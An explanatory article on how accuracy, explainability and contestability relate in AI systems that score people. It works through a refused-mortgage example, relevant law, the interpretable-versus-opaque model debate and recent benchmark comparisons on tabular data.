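# Explainability, accuracy and the ability to contest AI decisions

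## What do accuracy, explainability and contestability mean?

Banks, employers, welfare offices and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to score people and to recommend what to do about them. Most of these systems contain a model, which is a rule for turning inputs into an output. A computer fits this rule to records of past cases. Accuracy is how often the model's outputs are right. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out how the model reached its outputs. Contestability is whether someone who thinks a decision is wrong can get it reviewed and changed. Researchers disagree over whether designers must give up accuracy to get explainability, and over how much contestability depends on explainability.

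Technical, legal and design researchers use the same terms to mean different things. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and reports interviews with 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI. Applying the terms to a single case helps to make their meanings clear.

### A refused mortgage

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine that Aisha wants a mortgage for her first house. The bank's automated system turns her down because her debt-to-income ratio, the share of her income that goes to debt payments, is too high. But the ratio may be wrong because of a clerical error, an incorrect formula or an outdated record.

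Suppose it is an out-of-date record. With invented figures, say Aisha earns $4,000 a month and the bank's file shows debt payments of $2,000 a month, a debt-to-income ratio of 50%. She finished paying off an $800-a-month car loan in the spring, but nobody updated the file, so her true ratio is 30%.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates the parts of such a decision. The data are the entries on Aisha's file. From these the model estimates the probability that she will repay, say 0.82. The bank has chosen to lend only above a threshold of 0.90, so it refuses. The model produces only the estimate, and the bank's rule turns it into a decision. The bank wants to know whether Aisha would repay, but that is not on the file because nobody can observe it on the day she applies.

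The bank then writes to Aisha, giving "debt-to-income ratio" as its reason for refusing her application. US law allows a reason this brief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the rule about refusal notices. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, which must be factors it actually scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Aisha therefore learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her, but not that the bank recorded it as 50%.

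### Accuracy, and whose errors it counts

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's output is right. For a lender, the right output is to approve people who would repay and refuse people who would not.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. If it lends to all of them, it is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%. If it instead uses a model that refuses 50 people who would default and 50 who would repay, it still lends to the other 50 defaulters. That makes 100 mistakes, so its accuracy is again 90%. Although accuracy is the same in both cases, using the model halves the number of bad loans and turns away 50 people who would have repaid. The accuracy figure also doesn't show who those 50 people are. They might live all over town, or 40 of them might live in one district whose records are out of date.

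Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.95 the bank would turn away more good borrowers, and at 0.80 it would lend to more people who default. Freiesleben and colleagues call this accepting an inductive risk, and they treat the choice of threshold as an ethical decision that the lender has to make and that data cannot settle. The lender finds out which borrowers default but seldom finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it has the least opportunity to count the errors that hurt applicants.

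High overall accuracy does little to help a person who receives a wrong decision. In another example, Huang and Grote point out that if a model is 95% accurate, someone who disputes its output has to argue that they probably belong to the 5% it gets wrong. Researchers often report other measures of predictive performance, some of which count false positives and false negatives separately. The term "accuracy" is also used loosely to cover these measures.

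### Models people can follow, and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. The usual example in lending is a points scorecard. Suppose Aisha starts with 100 points, loses 40 for a ratio above 45%, gains 15 for six years with the same employer, and needs 90 to pass. She has 75, so she fails. Anyone can redo the sum by hand and see that she would have had 115 without the deduction.

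The bank might instead use a deep neural network, or an ensemble that pools the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Nobody can follow these models from input to output in that way, so they are called opaque, or black boxes. The bank can add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a file like Aisha's, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation. SHAP divides the score among the inputs, using a scheme from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the input that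 would have changed the output, for instance "with a ratio below 38%, you would have been approved".

With the scorecard, Aisha checks the same calculation that the bank used. With LIME, she reads a second, simpler model of how the bank's model behaves for files similar to hers. Faithfulness is how closely such an explanation matches what the black box computed. It can be poor, so a post-hoc explanation can be easy to read but wrong. Garouani and colleagues report the criticism that LIME and SHAP only approximate the black box around a given input and miss its underlying nature. They also note that the field has no standard measure for ranking explanation methods.

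An interpretable model can be wrong too. The scorecard would have refused Aisha, as the network did, because both use the same incorrect entry.

Explainability, as most people use the word, covers both routes. Schmude and colleagues define it as providing information about a system's logic, core parameters and specific purposes. Transparency is broader and means the availability of information about a system, including the fact that someone used it, what data went in, how it works and how often it errs. Aisha might receive a perfectly faithful explanation of her score and still not know that the model is wrong about one applicant in ten.

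### Three causes of opacity

Complexity is the cause of opacity that engineers talk about most. A large network passes Aisha's file through a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and no single number along the way stands for "risky borrower". Even the people who built it can print out every number without learning why it made its decision. Another cause is secrecy, where the owner could show how the model works but chooses not to, usually to protect a trade secret. Some models are also opaque to people who lack the expertise to understand what they are shown.

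A European case shows that secrecy and lack of expertise are separate obstacles to understanding an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, was then asked what the firm had to disclose. It ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. If the firm believes that this would expose a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or a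 court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. The judges added that handing over the algorithm would not be an adequate explanation, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

The same holds for Aisha's bank. If it publishes its neural network in full, the network is no longer secret but is still complex. If it switches to a simple scorecard but keeps it secret, she can't check anything. Even if it publishes the scorecard, she may not know what "revolving utilisation" means or whether 40 points is a reasonable penalty. Huang and Grote cite the argument that reading algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople can't be assumed to have. Hiring a statistician would help her interpret the system, but only if the bank discloses it. Opacity also depends on the person, so the bank's own analyst may find the same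 scorecard perfectly clear.

Removing all three would still not show her the 50%. To see it, she needs her own record, which is separate from any explanation of the model.

### Contesting a decision, adapting to it, and defending the model

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it reviewed and reversed. People often confuse it with recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision in future. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the two differ in whether the original decision is assumed to be correct. Offering Aisha recourse means accepting that she is a poor risk and telling her how she might become a better one, whereas she would contest the refusal on the grounds that she would have repaid.

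Aisha's recourse advice would be to get her ratio below 38% and apply again. She has already done so. If she trusts the advice, she will find money to pay down other debts, and the car loan will still be on the file. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes a cooperative relationship, whereas contesting is adversarial. The bank may not want her to find the mistake, since that could reduce trust in it or expose it to liability.

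Huang and Grote's definition of contestability is narrower than the one above. They define it as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need only be good enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. A letter from the car lender confirming the payoff would surely be enough. But if nobody at the bank has the authority to reopen a file, Aisha can't use that evidence to get a review, which is why "practical ability" belongs in the definition.

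A bank may respond to Aisha's complaint by saying that its model is tested and reliable. That response addresses what Huang and Grote call justification, which is whether using the model is defensible overall, for everyone it might be applied to. The evidence for justification is the model's track record and considerations such as fairness and legitimacy. Experts have to produce most of that evidence, and the developers and the institution bear the burden of proof. If Aisha contests her decision, the burden of proof falls on her. The bank can be entirely right about its thousands of other applicants and still be wrong about her, and a successful challenge would prove very little about the model.

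Some people draw the boundary more widely. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of written submissions on AI policy, found support for letting people contest an algorithm's design, its training data and its effects on whole groups. These challenges are worthwhile, but they need different evidence from Aisha's.

### Who decides, and who can object

So far the bank's system has acted alone, but in many institutions a human formally makes the decision while relying on an AI system's output. This is called an AI-augmented decision. For example, a loan officer sees the 0.82, looks through the file and signs the refusal.

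Much of the law depends on this distinction. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and where it permits them, it gives people the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. Draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) counts a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A person's signature alone may not count as meaningful involvement. An arrangement that seems augmented can still involve an automated decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA produces scores and leaves the lending decision to banks, but the Court of Justice held, in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that the score is itself an automated decision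 where banks give it a determining role in granting credit.

American lenders often combine a score with an officer's judgment. Under the CFPB commentary, if an applicant's score is borderline and an officer refuses the loan after reviewing the record, the reasons in the letter must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. This makes the decision harder for the applicant to work out. Huang and Grote set such cases aside because an officer can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, so the person contesting the decision needs to know both how the score was produced and how the officer used it.

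Who can object depends on whether the decision is automated or augmented. If a refusal is fully automated, the first person able to object may well be Aisha herself, after the event. If it is augmented, the officer, as operator, can reject the recommendation before it becomes a decision, if he has reason to doubt it. After either kind of decision, a reviewer inside the bank or at a regulator can reopen the case, and a court can order the bank to explain or reconsider its decision. Some people lack the means to contest a decision themselves, and submissions in *Conceptualising Contestability* proposed that lawyers, government and other groups should be able to do so on their behalf.

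When all goes well, these people form a correction loop. Someone notices an error, challenges it, and gets it reviewed and reversed. The institution then fixes the data or the model that caused it.

Two claims about cases like Aisha's need testing. The first is that explainability reduces accuracy, so a bank that replaced its network with a scorecard to let her check the sum would make more mistakes about its applicants overall. Garouani and colleagues describe one camp that expects accuracy to fall as explainability rises and another that thinks this trade-off is uncommon in practice. The second claim is that opacity makes errors harder to correct, so an error like the stale car loan lasts longer and does more damage when the people who could spot it cannot see the record, the reasons or the model.

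## Why might an explainable model be less accurate?

If Aisha's bank uses only models that people can follow, it rules out most of the models it could have used, and the most accurate one may be among them. This is the basic argument that explainability reduces accuracy. It applies only when a model is opaque because it is complex. If the bank publishes a scorecard it had kept secret, every applicant's score stays the same, and adding a LIME explanation to a neural network doesn't change the network's outputs.

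### Choosing from a smaller class of models

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) sets out the argument formally. Researchers don't agree on what makes a model interpretable, so the paper does not define it. It assumes that someone has judged each model under consideration to be interpretable or not. A learning algorithm normally searches all of these models for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. If the bank insists on interpretability, the algorithm searches only the models judged interpretable.

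The chosen model's error rate on new cases has two parts:

error of the chosen model = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from learning from a limited number of past cases, since the algorithm may pick a model that fitted those cases by luck.

Restricting the class to interpretable models can't reduce approximation error, because the best interpretable model was already in the full class. Estimation error often falls, because a smaller class contains fewer models that could fit by luck. A standard upper bound on estimation error grows with the square root of the ratio of the class's capacity (a measure of how many different patterns of answers it can produce) to the number of cases. The bank loses accuracy if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls.

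### A worked example

Suppose the bank also screens card payments for fraud, using two yes/no features: whether the payment comes from abroad, and whether the card owner's phone is abroad. If both are abroad, the owner is travelling. If neither is, the owner is at home. If only one is abroad, someone else has the card. Assume all four combinations are equally common.

A scorecard might add 1 point if a payment comes from abroad, subtract 1 point if the customer's phone is abroad, and flag any payment that scores 1 or more.

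| Payment from abroad | Phone abroad | Fraud | Points | Scorecard's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | Accept |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Flag |
| No | Yes | Yes | −1 | Accept (wrong) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | Accept |

This scorecard gets three of the four right, or 75%, and no other choice of points does better. To get all four right, both mismatches would have to reach the threshold and both matches would have to stay below it. But the two mismatches have the same total points as the two matches, because each pair includes the payment's points once and the phone's points once. So if both mismatches reach the threshold, at least one match must too.

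A two-level decision tree that checks the payment and then the phone gets all four right. The scorecard's 25-point shortfall is entirely approximation error, so more data would not reduce it.

But the tree is about as easy to follow as the scorecard, so a bank that only wanted a readable model would lose no accuracy. The scorecard is less accurate here because it can only add up points. An analyst who noticed the pattern could fix the scorecard by adding a new feature, "phone and payment in different countries", and it would then need only one line.

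### When accuracy falls, stays the same or rises

Dziugaite and colleagues show that restricting the bank to interpretable models can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. If the bank has far more data than the capacity of the full class requires, estimation error is already small, and shrinking the class reduces it only slightly. Accuracy then falls if no interpretable model comes close to the best model in the full class, as in the fraud example, and stays about the same if one does. With less data, the fall in estimation error can equal or exceed the rise in approximation error, so accuracy can stay the same or improve.

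A simpler model can be more accurate when there are few records. Suppose the phone in the example is now irrelevant, and payments from abroad are fraudulent and domestic ones are not, except that chance reverses the outcome 30% of the time. No model can then be right more than 70% of the time. Suppose also that the bank has records of only 20 payments, five for each combination of phone and origin. A two-level tree follows the majority within each combination, but with only five payments that majority is misleading about 16% of the time, so the tree's expected accuracy on new payments is 63.5%. A simpler rule that uses only the payment's origin bases each answer on ten payments, and its expected accuracy is 66%. With thousands of records, the simpler rule would lose its advantage because both would get close to 70%.

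This analysis simplifies by treating interpretability as a yes-or-no property, decided without looking at the training data, though in practice it varies from reader to reader. It also takes the data as given. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes how her team tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the simpler models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

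### The cost in computing time

Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, an algorithm may not be able to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues use the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "flag the payment if it is large and from abroad, or at night and on a new card, or online and to a first-time payee". If some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, and computer scientists widely believe that no such algorithm exists.

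The task becomes manageable if the algorithm may instead write the rule as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each an "or" of three simple facts. With 20 yes/no features there are 64,000 such conditions to consider, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to read. It also takes more data to learn. The bound on the number of cases needed grows with the cube of the number of features, while for the short rule it grows in proportion to the number of features. The short rule can be just as accurate, but finding it may take too long. If the bank has to stop the search early, it ends up with a less accurate short rule than the best one available.

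These results describe the worst case, and real datasets can be easier. Rudin reports that CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, took less than a minute on a set of criminal records from Florida.

### How noise narrows the gap

Noise here means the part of an outcome that the inputs don't determine. Some owners, for example, leave their phones at home when they travel. If the original rule still holds, so that a mismatch means fraud, but chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, the tree is right 70% of the time. The scorecard is right 70% of the time on the three combinations it handles properly and 30% of the time on the one it gets backwards. Its average is therefore 60%, and the gap between the two models falls from 25 points to 10.

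If chance reverses a share *p* of the outcomes, it multiplies the accuracy gap between any two models by 1 − 2*p*. At 10% noise the scorecard would trail by 20 points, and at 50% both models would be right half the time.

The source of the noise matters. If owners and thieves really are that unpredictable, the bank loses 10 points of accuracy by using the scorecard. But suppose the outcomes follow the rule perfectly and clerks mislabelled 30% of the records at random. Then the tree is right about every actual payment and the scorecard is wrong about a quarter of them, so the real gap is 25 points, although the measured gap is only 10. Both kinds of noise probably occur. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, and suspect that clerical errors account for part of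 this.

### Breiman's dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling* that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability. When he showed Colorado judges a tree about court delays, one of them immediately picked out the slow district. But he gave trees only a B for prediction, while random forests, which take a vote among many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

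Breiman backed up these grades with error rates. When recognising letters of the alphabet, a forest was wrong 3.4% of the time and a single tree 12.4%. On a diabetes dataset the difference was much smaller, 24.2% for the forest and 25.3% for the tree. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the firm Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. He had found that all the models he fitted with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that an elaborate scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

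Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley and says that such results are the norm, at least for noisy problems with data in tables. The size of the gaps in practice has to be measured, but Rudin also has theoretical objections to Breiman's view. One is that Breiman used weak examples of simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that builds a tree one question at a time, choosing whichever question helps most at that step. In the fraud example, half the payments from abroad are fraudulent and so are half the domestic ones, so asking whether a payment is from abroad does not help on its own. Neither does asking about the phone. A program that looks only one step ahead therefore has no basis for choosing either question, although the two answers together show whether a payment is fraudulent. Modern algorithms can search for the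 best small tree as a whole.

Linear models were Breiman's other standard of simplicity, and Rudin considers them too restrictive. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall with age in a straight line. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve, so the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off. People can still read the model one curve at a time. But a basic GAM still adds up separate contributions, so it would do no better than the scorecard on the fraud example.

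### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin's other objection starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

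The Rashomon set is the set of models in a class whose error is within some tolerance of the lowest error in that class. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model in the class with an error rate of 21% or less. Models in the set can give different results for the same applicant, which may give that person grounds for appeal. Breiman concluded that statisticians should not read too much into any one model. Rudin argues that if the set is large, it probably contains a model that is both interpretable and accurate.

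Why would the set be large? Semenova and colleagues propose that it starts with noise:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of cases to another.
2. Complex models therefore tend to do noticeably worse on new cases than on the cases used to train them.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-out cases notices this and moves to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one.
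5. With so many good models available, a still simpler one is likely to be among them.

The researchers proved some of these steps under particular assumptions and tested others. When they added noise to four datasets, the tree depth that performed best on held-out cases fell. In another experiment, they added up to 25% noise to 12 datasets, and the number of good trees of a fixed depth rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

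The argument also has to assume that simple functions approximate complex ones well, because noise does not guarantee that any of the good models are simple. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models if every good complex model has a simple model close to it and small changes to a model make only small changes to its error. The larger the set, the more simple models it contains.

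The same paper gives an example in which a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. A random selection of 526 will then, with 99% probability, include one about as good as the best of all 100,000. The researchers concede that real scorecards aren't a random selection from all possible models, and that most of the paper's conditions are hard to verify. In practice, they suggest running several very different algorithms on the data. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

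In the fraud example, whether a simple model qualifies depends on the noise and the tolerance. A rule must flag or accept each of the four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules. With no noise and a tolerance of 10 points, the Rashomon set contains only the correct rule, since the next best are 25 points less accurate. At 30% noise, four more rules come within 10 points, all of them scorecards. Noise has added simple models to the set, as Rudin predicts. But 10 points is a lot of accuracy for a bank to give up. With a tolerance of one point, the scorecards would qualify only if chance reversed at least 48% of the outcomes, and the best rule would then be right at most 52% of the time.

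Noise therefore shrinks the gap between a good model and a poor approximation to it, but a noticeable gap remains unless the noise is extreme. In this example, the gap disappears when the class of simple models includes the right rule, as the class of small trees does. Rudin counts small trees as simple, so the example is no objection to her view if "simple" is taken that broadly. But it is evidence against treating noise alone as proof that a scorecard will be accurate enough. The amount of data also matters. Analysts switch to simpler models in step 3 because estimation error makes the complex ones less accurate, and with enough data they have less reason to switch.

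*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, concludes that black boxes have no performance advantage over interpretable models, but its evidence is weaker than this. Researchers have proved only in specific cases that noisy processes tend to produce many good models. A large Rashomon effect, meaning that many good models exist, correlates with the existence of simple, accurate ones.

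### Why images and language are different

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. In a deterministic problem, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, the input determines the answer. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is noisy because the borrower may lose their job next year, which today's data can't reveal. Breiman's figures fit this distinction. His forest had a large advantage at recognising letters, where the right answer is nearly always clear from the image, but hardly any at predicting diabetes.

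Noise narrows the gap between a good model and a poor approximation, so the gap is wider when there is no noise. Simple models also gain less from their lower estimation error in that case. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect model, the bound on its estimation error can fall in inverse proportion to the number of cases, instead of to the square root of that number. Four times as many cases then cut the bound to a quarter instead of half. If only the complex class contains such a model, this faster learning can outweigh the simple class's advantage of being small.

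Simple functions also approximate complex ones badly when the inputs are pixels. Unlike a debt-to-income ratio, a single pixel means nothing by itself, and moving the camera slightly puts the same chair on different pixels. Rudin accepts that a short rule about a few pixels makes no sense.

Image problems do have many good models. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained image-recognition networks in batches of 100, changing random elements such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. Many of the networks in a batch were about equally accurate. But they were all neural networks of the same design, so a person could not follow any of them. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, notes that the Rashomon effect is even stronger in more flexible families of models. A large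 Rashomon set may therefore reflect the flexibility of the family rather than the existence of a simple model. Rudin's 2018 version of the argument also requires the models in the set to make diverse predictions, and Apicella and colleagues found that models in larger sets did not necessarily disagree more.

For images, Rudin suggests building some interpretability into the network. One such design identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of the training photographs, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can see which comparisons decided the answer, but a deep network still calculates how similar the parts are.

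Rudin classes language as deterministic too. This fits a task such as identifying which language a sentence is in, but it fits language models less well, because they learn by predicting the next word and many different words could follow "she put the book on the". Their task is therefore noisy, and by the argument from noise we would expect a simple model to do as well. The difficulty is again approximation, since no scorecard or small tree comes close to a large network at continuing arbitrary text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps the network and constrains its training so that it must build its output from a fixed library of concepts.

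## How much accuracy is lost in models that score people?

Lenders, courts, welfare offices and hospitals keep many of their records as tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as age or debt-to-income ratio. If the argument from noise is right, interpretable models should do well on such data. In several comparisons, the best interpretable model came within about a point of the best opaque one in overall accuracy. But the gap was wider on some datasets and by some measures, and a new kind of opaque model has recently outperformed the older ones.

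### The older comparisons

Johansson and co-authors compared opaque and interpretable models on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and found an average accuracy gap of less than 5 points. Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp tested both kinds of model on nearly 100 datasets, covering subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an interpretable model could replace an opaque one without any loss of accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. On the other 30 or so datasets, the interpretable model was less accurate.

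The same article describes one team's model of loan default that an average bank customer could understand. It was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box. The article also reports that COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict future arrests, was no more accurate than a simple model that uses only age and criminal history.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, studied two public-policy tasks in more detail. The first used 1,044 records of Portuguese students, with 33 features, to predict who would fail the final year of high school and so needed tutoring. The second used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, with 20 features, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

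The opaque models were random forests, a variant called extra trees, and XGBoost. XGBoost is an implementation of boosted trees, which builds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The interpretable models were a decision tree and three linear models, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard adds up points.

The researchers assumed that the school could tutor a quarter of its students and that the assessors could inspect a quarter of the houses. So, in addition to accuracy, they measured precision in the top 25%, meaning the share of the cases flagged there that were real.

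| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89% (XGBoost) | 88% (logistic regression) | 1 point |
| Students | Precision in top 25% | 77% (XGBoost) | 77% (logistic regression) | None |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% (all three) | 88% (logistic regression) | 1 point |
| Houses | Precision in top 25% | 85% (XGBoost) | 78% (decision tree) | 7 points |

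A 7-point gap in precision, which the accuracy figures don't show, means 7 more wasted visits for every 100 houses the assessors inspect.

The result also depended on which interpretable model the researchers used. On the student data, the decision tree was right 82% of the time, 7 points behind XGBoost, and its precision was 19 points lower. A dummy model that ignored the features was right 77% of the time, so the tree improved on it by less than half as much as XGBoost and logistic regression did.

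Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) found a wider gap in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, which compared models that predicted heart disease from the records of 303 patients, with 13 features each. A neural network was right 84.4% of the time, a random forest 77.5%, a decision tree 73.9% and a linear regression 63.4%. A support vector machine, an opaque method that here drew a curved boundary between sick and healthy patients, scored 82.3%. The tree trailed the network by 10.5 points, but that is only about 32 of the 303 patients, and the difference was not statistically significant.

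### What one point means for 100,000 people

Suppose a lender could score 100,000 applicants with either of two models that have the accuracies in the table's first row. The opaque model would make 11,000 wrong decisions and the interpretable one 12,000, so each percentage point of accuracy lost adds 1,000 wrong decisions.

These are net figures, and the number of people affected can be much larger. For example, the opaque model might be right and the interpretable one wrong about 4,000 applicants, while the reverse is true of another 3,000. The gap would still be one point, but the decision for 7,000 people would depend on which model the lender chose. Such disagreement between about equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity.

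The net figure also doesn't show how many of the extra 1,000 mistakes are bad loans and how many are wrongful refusals.

A dataset may be too small to establish an accuracy gap that would matter at this scale. A one-point gap on Bell's student data is about ten students, and a different sample of students could easily have reversed it.

### Has the gap widened?

For years, boosted trees were usually the most accurate models for tabular data, but tabular foundation models now compete with them. These are large neural networks that developers train on a great many artificial tables. The user gives the trained network a table of past cases with their outcomes, along with the new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training. Such a model is even harder to follow than a boosted tree, because each prediction depends on a large network and on all the past cases at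 once.

*TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for these models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. The models averaged around 85% to 88% accuracy, against 83% to 86% for the trees. The paper says boosted trees may still be the better choice for large, well-labelled datasets from a single field, because they are simpler and cheaper to run.

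Most other recent results come from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard built on 51 datasets. It ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each dataset counts as a match, and the model with the lower error wins. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win about 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points.

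At the launch in 2025, boosted trees were still competitive, and foundation models excelled mainly on smaller datasets. By September 2026, the foundation models were well ahead. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives a rating of 1,382 to a tuned version of CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, and 1,747 to a foundation model called EXAONE-Tabular. That lead implies that EXAONE-Tabular would win on about 89% of datasets. A few weeks later, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported a rating of 1,676 for its own foundation model, which placed only eleventh. Even so, the TabAbax model should beat the default random forest, the type of model to which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, about 98% of the time.

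Ratings like these exaggerate the gap in accuracy, because a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by ten points. The leaderboard also compares each model's error with that of the best model for each dataset. On average, the best model's error was 16.3% lower than CatBoost's and 9.0% lower than EXAONE-Tabular's. These percentages are relative, and the leaderboard doesn't define error as the share of wrong answers. If it did, and CatBoost were wrong in 12% of cases, EXAONE-Tabular would be wrong in about 11%. A model can therefore win nine times out of ten and be only one percentage point more accurate.

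Interpretable models have improved too. One of the strongest is the explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model (GAM) that uses boosting to fit its curves. It can also include terms for pairs of features, so it could learn the rule that the scorecard could not learn in the fraud example. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, a 2026 review of model types, describes GAMs as still competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets.

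*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of interpretable models, covering 16 methods and 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a short formula did best. On the other 79, where the task was to choose between two answers, such as approving or refusing a loan, no method was consistently best. A dataset's characteristics, such as its size, did not predict which method would suit it. A lender that wants an accurate interpretable model therefore has to try several.

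Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another, while the figures for foundation models compare them with boosted trees, so the gap between interpretable and foundation models has to be estimated. If a good interpretable model is still about a point behind boosted trees, as in Bell's study, and foundation models are 1 to 4 points ahead of them, the gap is now between 2 and 5 points, or 2,000 to 5,000 more wrong decisions per 100,000 people. This estimate is crude because the datasets differ, but the gap has probably widened.

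This counts against one part of Rudin's case, the 2025 claim that complex neural networks had made no progress on noisy problems "because they can't". The networks' lead over boosted trees now looks too consistent to dismiss. The lead could still be smaller in lending or criminal justice than on the average dataset, since outcomes there are especially noisy. TabArena may not settle this, because its organisers left out datasets that raise obvious ethical concerns, and these may cover some of the uses that people most want to contest.

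Some researchers are trying to make foundation models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a foundation model estimates the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) in a single step. People could read the curves and check a score against them, but they couldn't follow how the network had produced the curves. Another approach explains a prediction by pointing to the past cases it is based on, much as doctors and lawyers compare a new case with old ones.

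### How a comparison can mislead

A badly built simple model makes the accuracy gap look too big. Herm and colleagues also tested their models on brain scans, 55% of which showed no tumour. Their linear regression was right about 44% of the scans, so it did worse than a rule that always answers "no tumour". They used its default settings, and linear regression is designed to predict numbers, not to choose between two answers. Its poor result on the heart data is therefore weak evidence about how well a well-built linear model could do. TabArena reduces this problem by trying 200 random combinations of settings for most models and, where possible, agreeing the range of settings with the models' developers.

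Researchers can also make a complex model look better than it is. Rudin recalls papers in which a new algorithm beat the old ones by tiny margins, sometimes because researchers had prepared the data differently for different methods or rerun an experiment until it gave the result they wanted.

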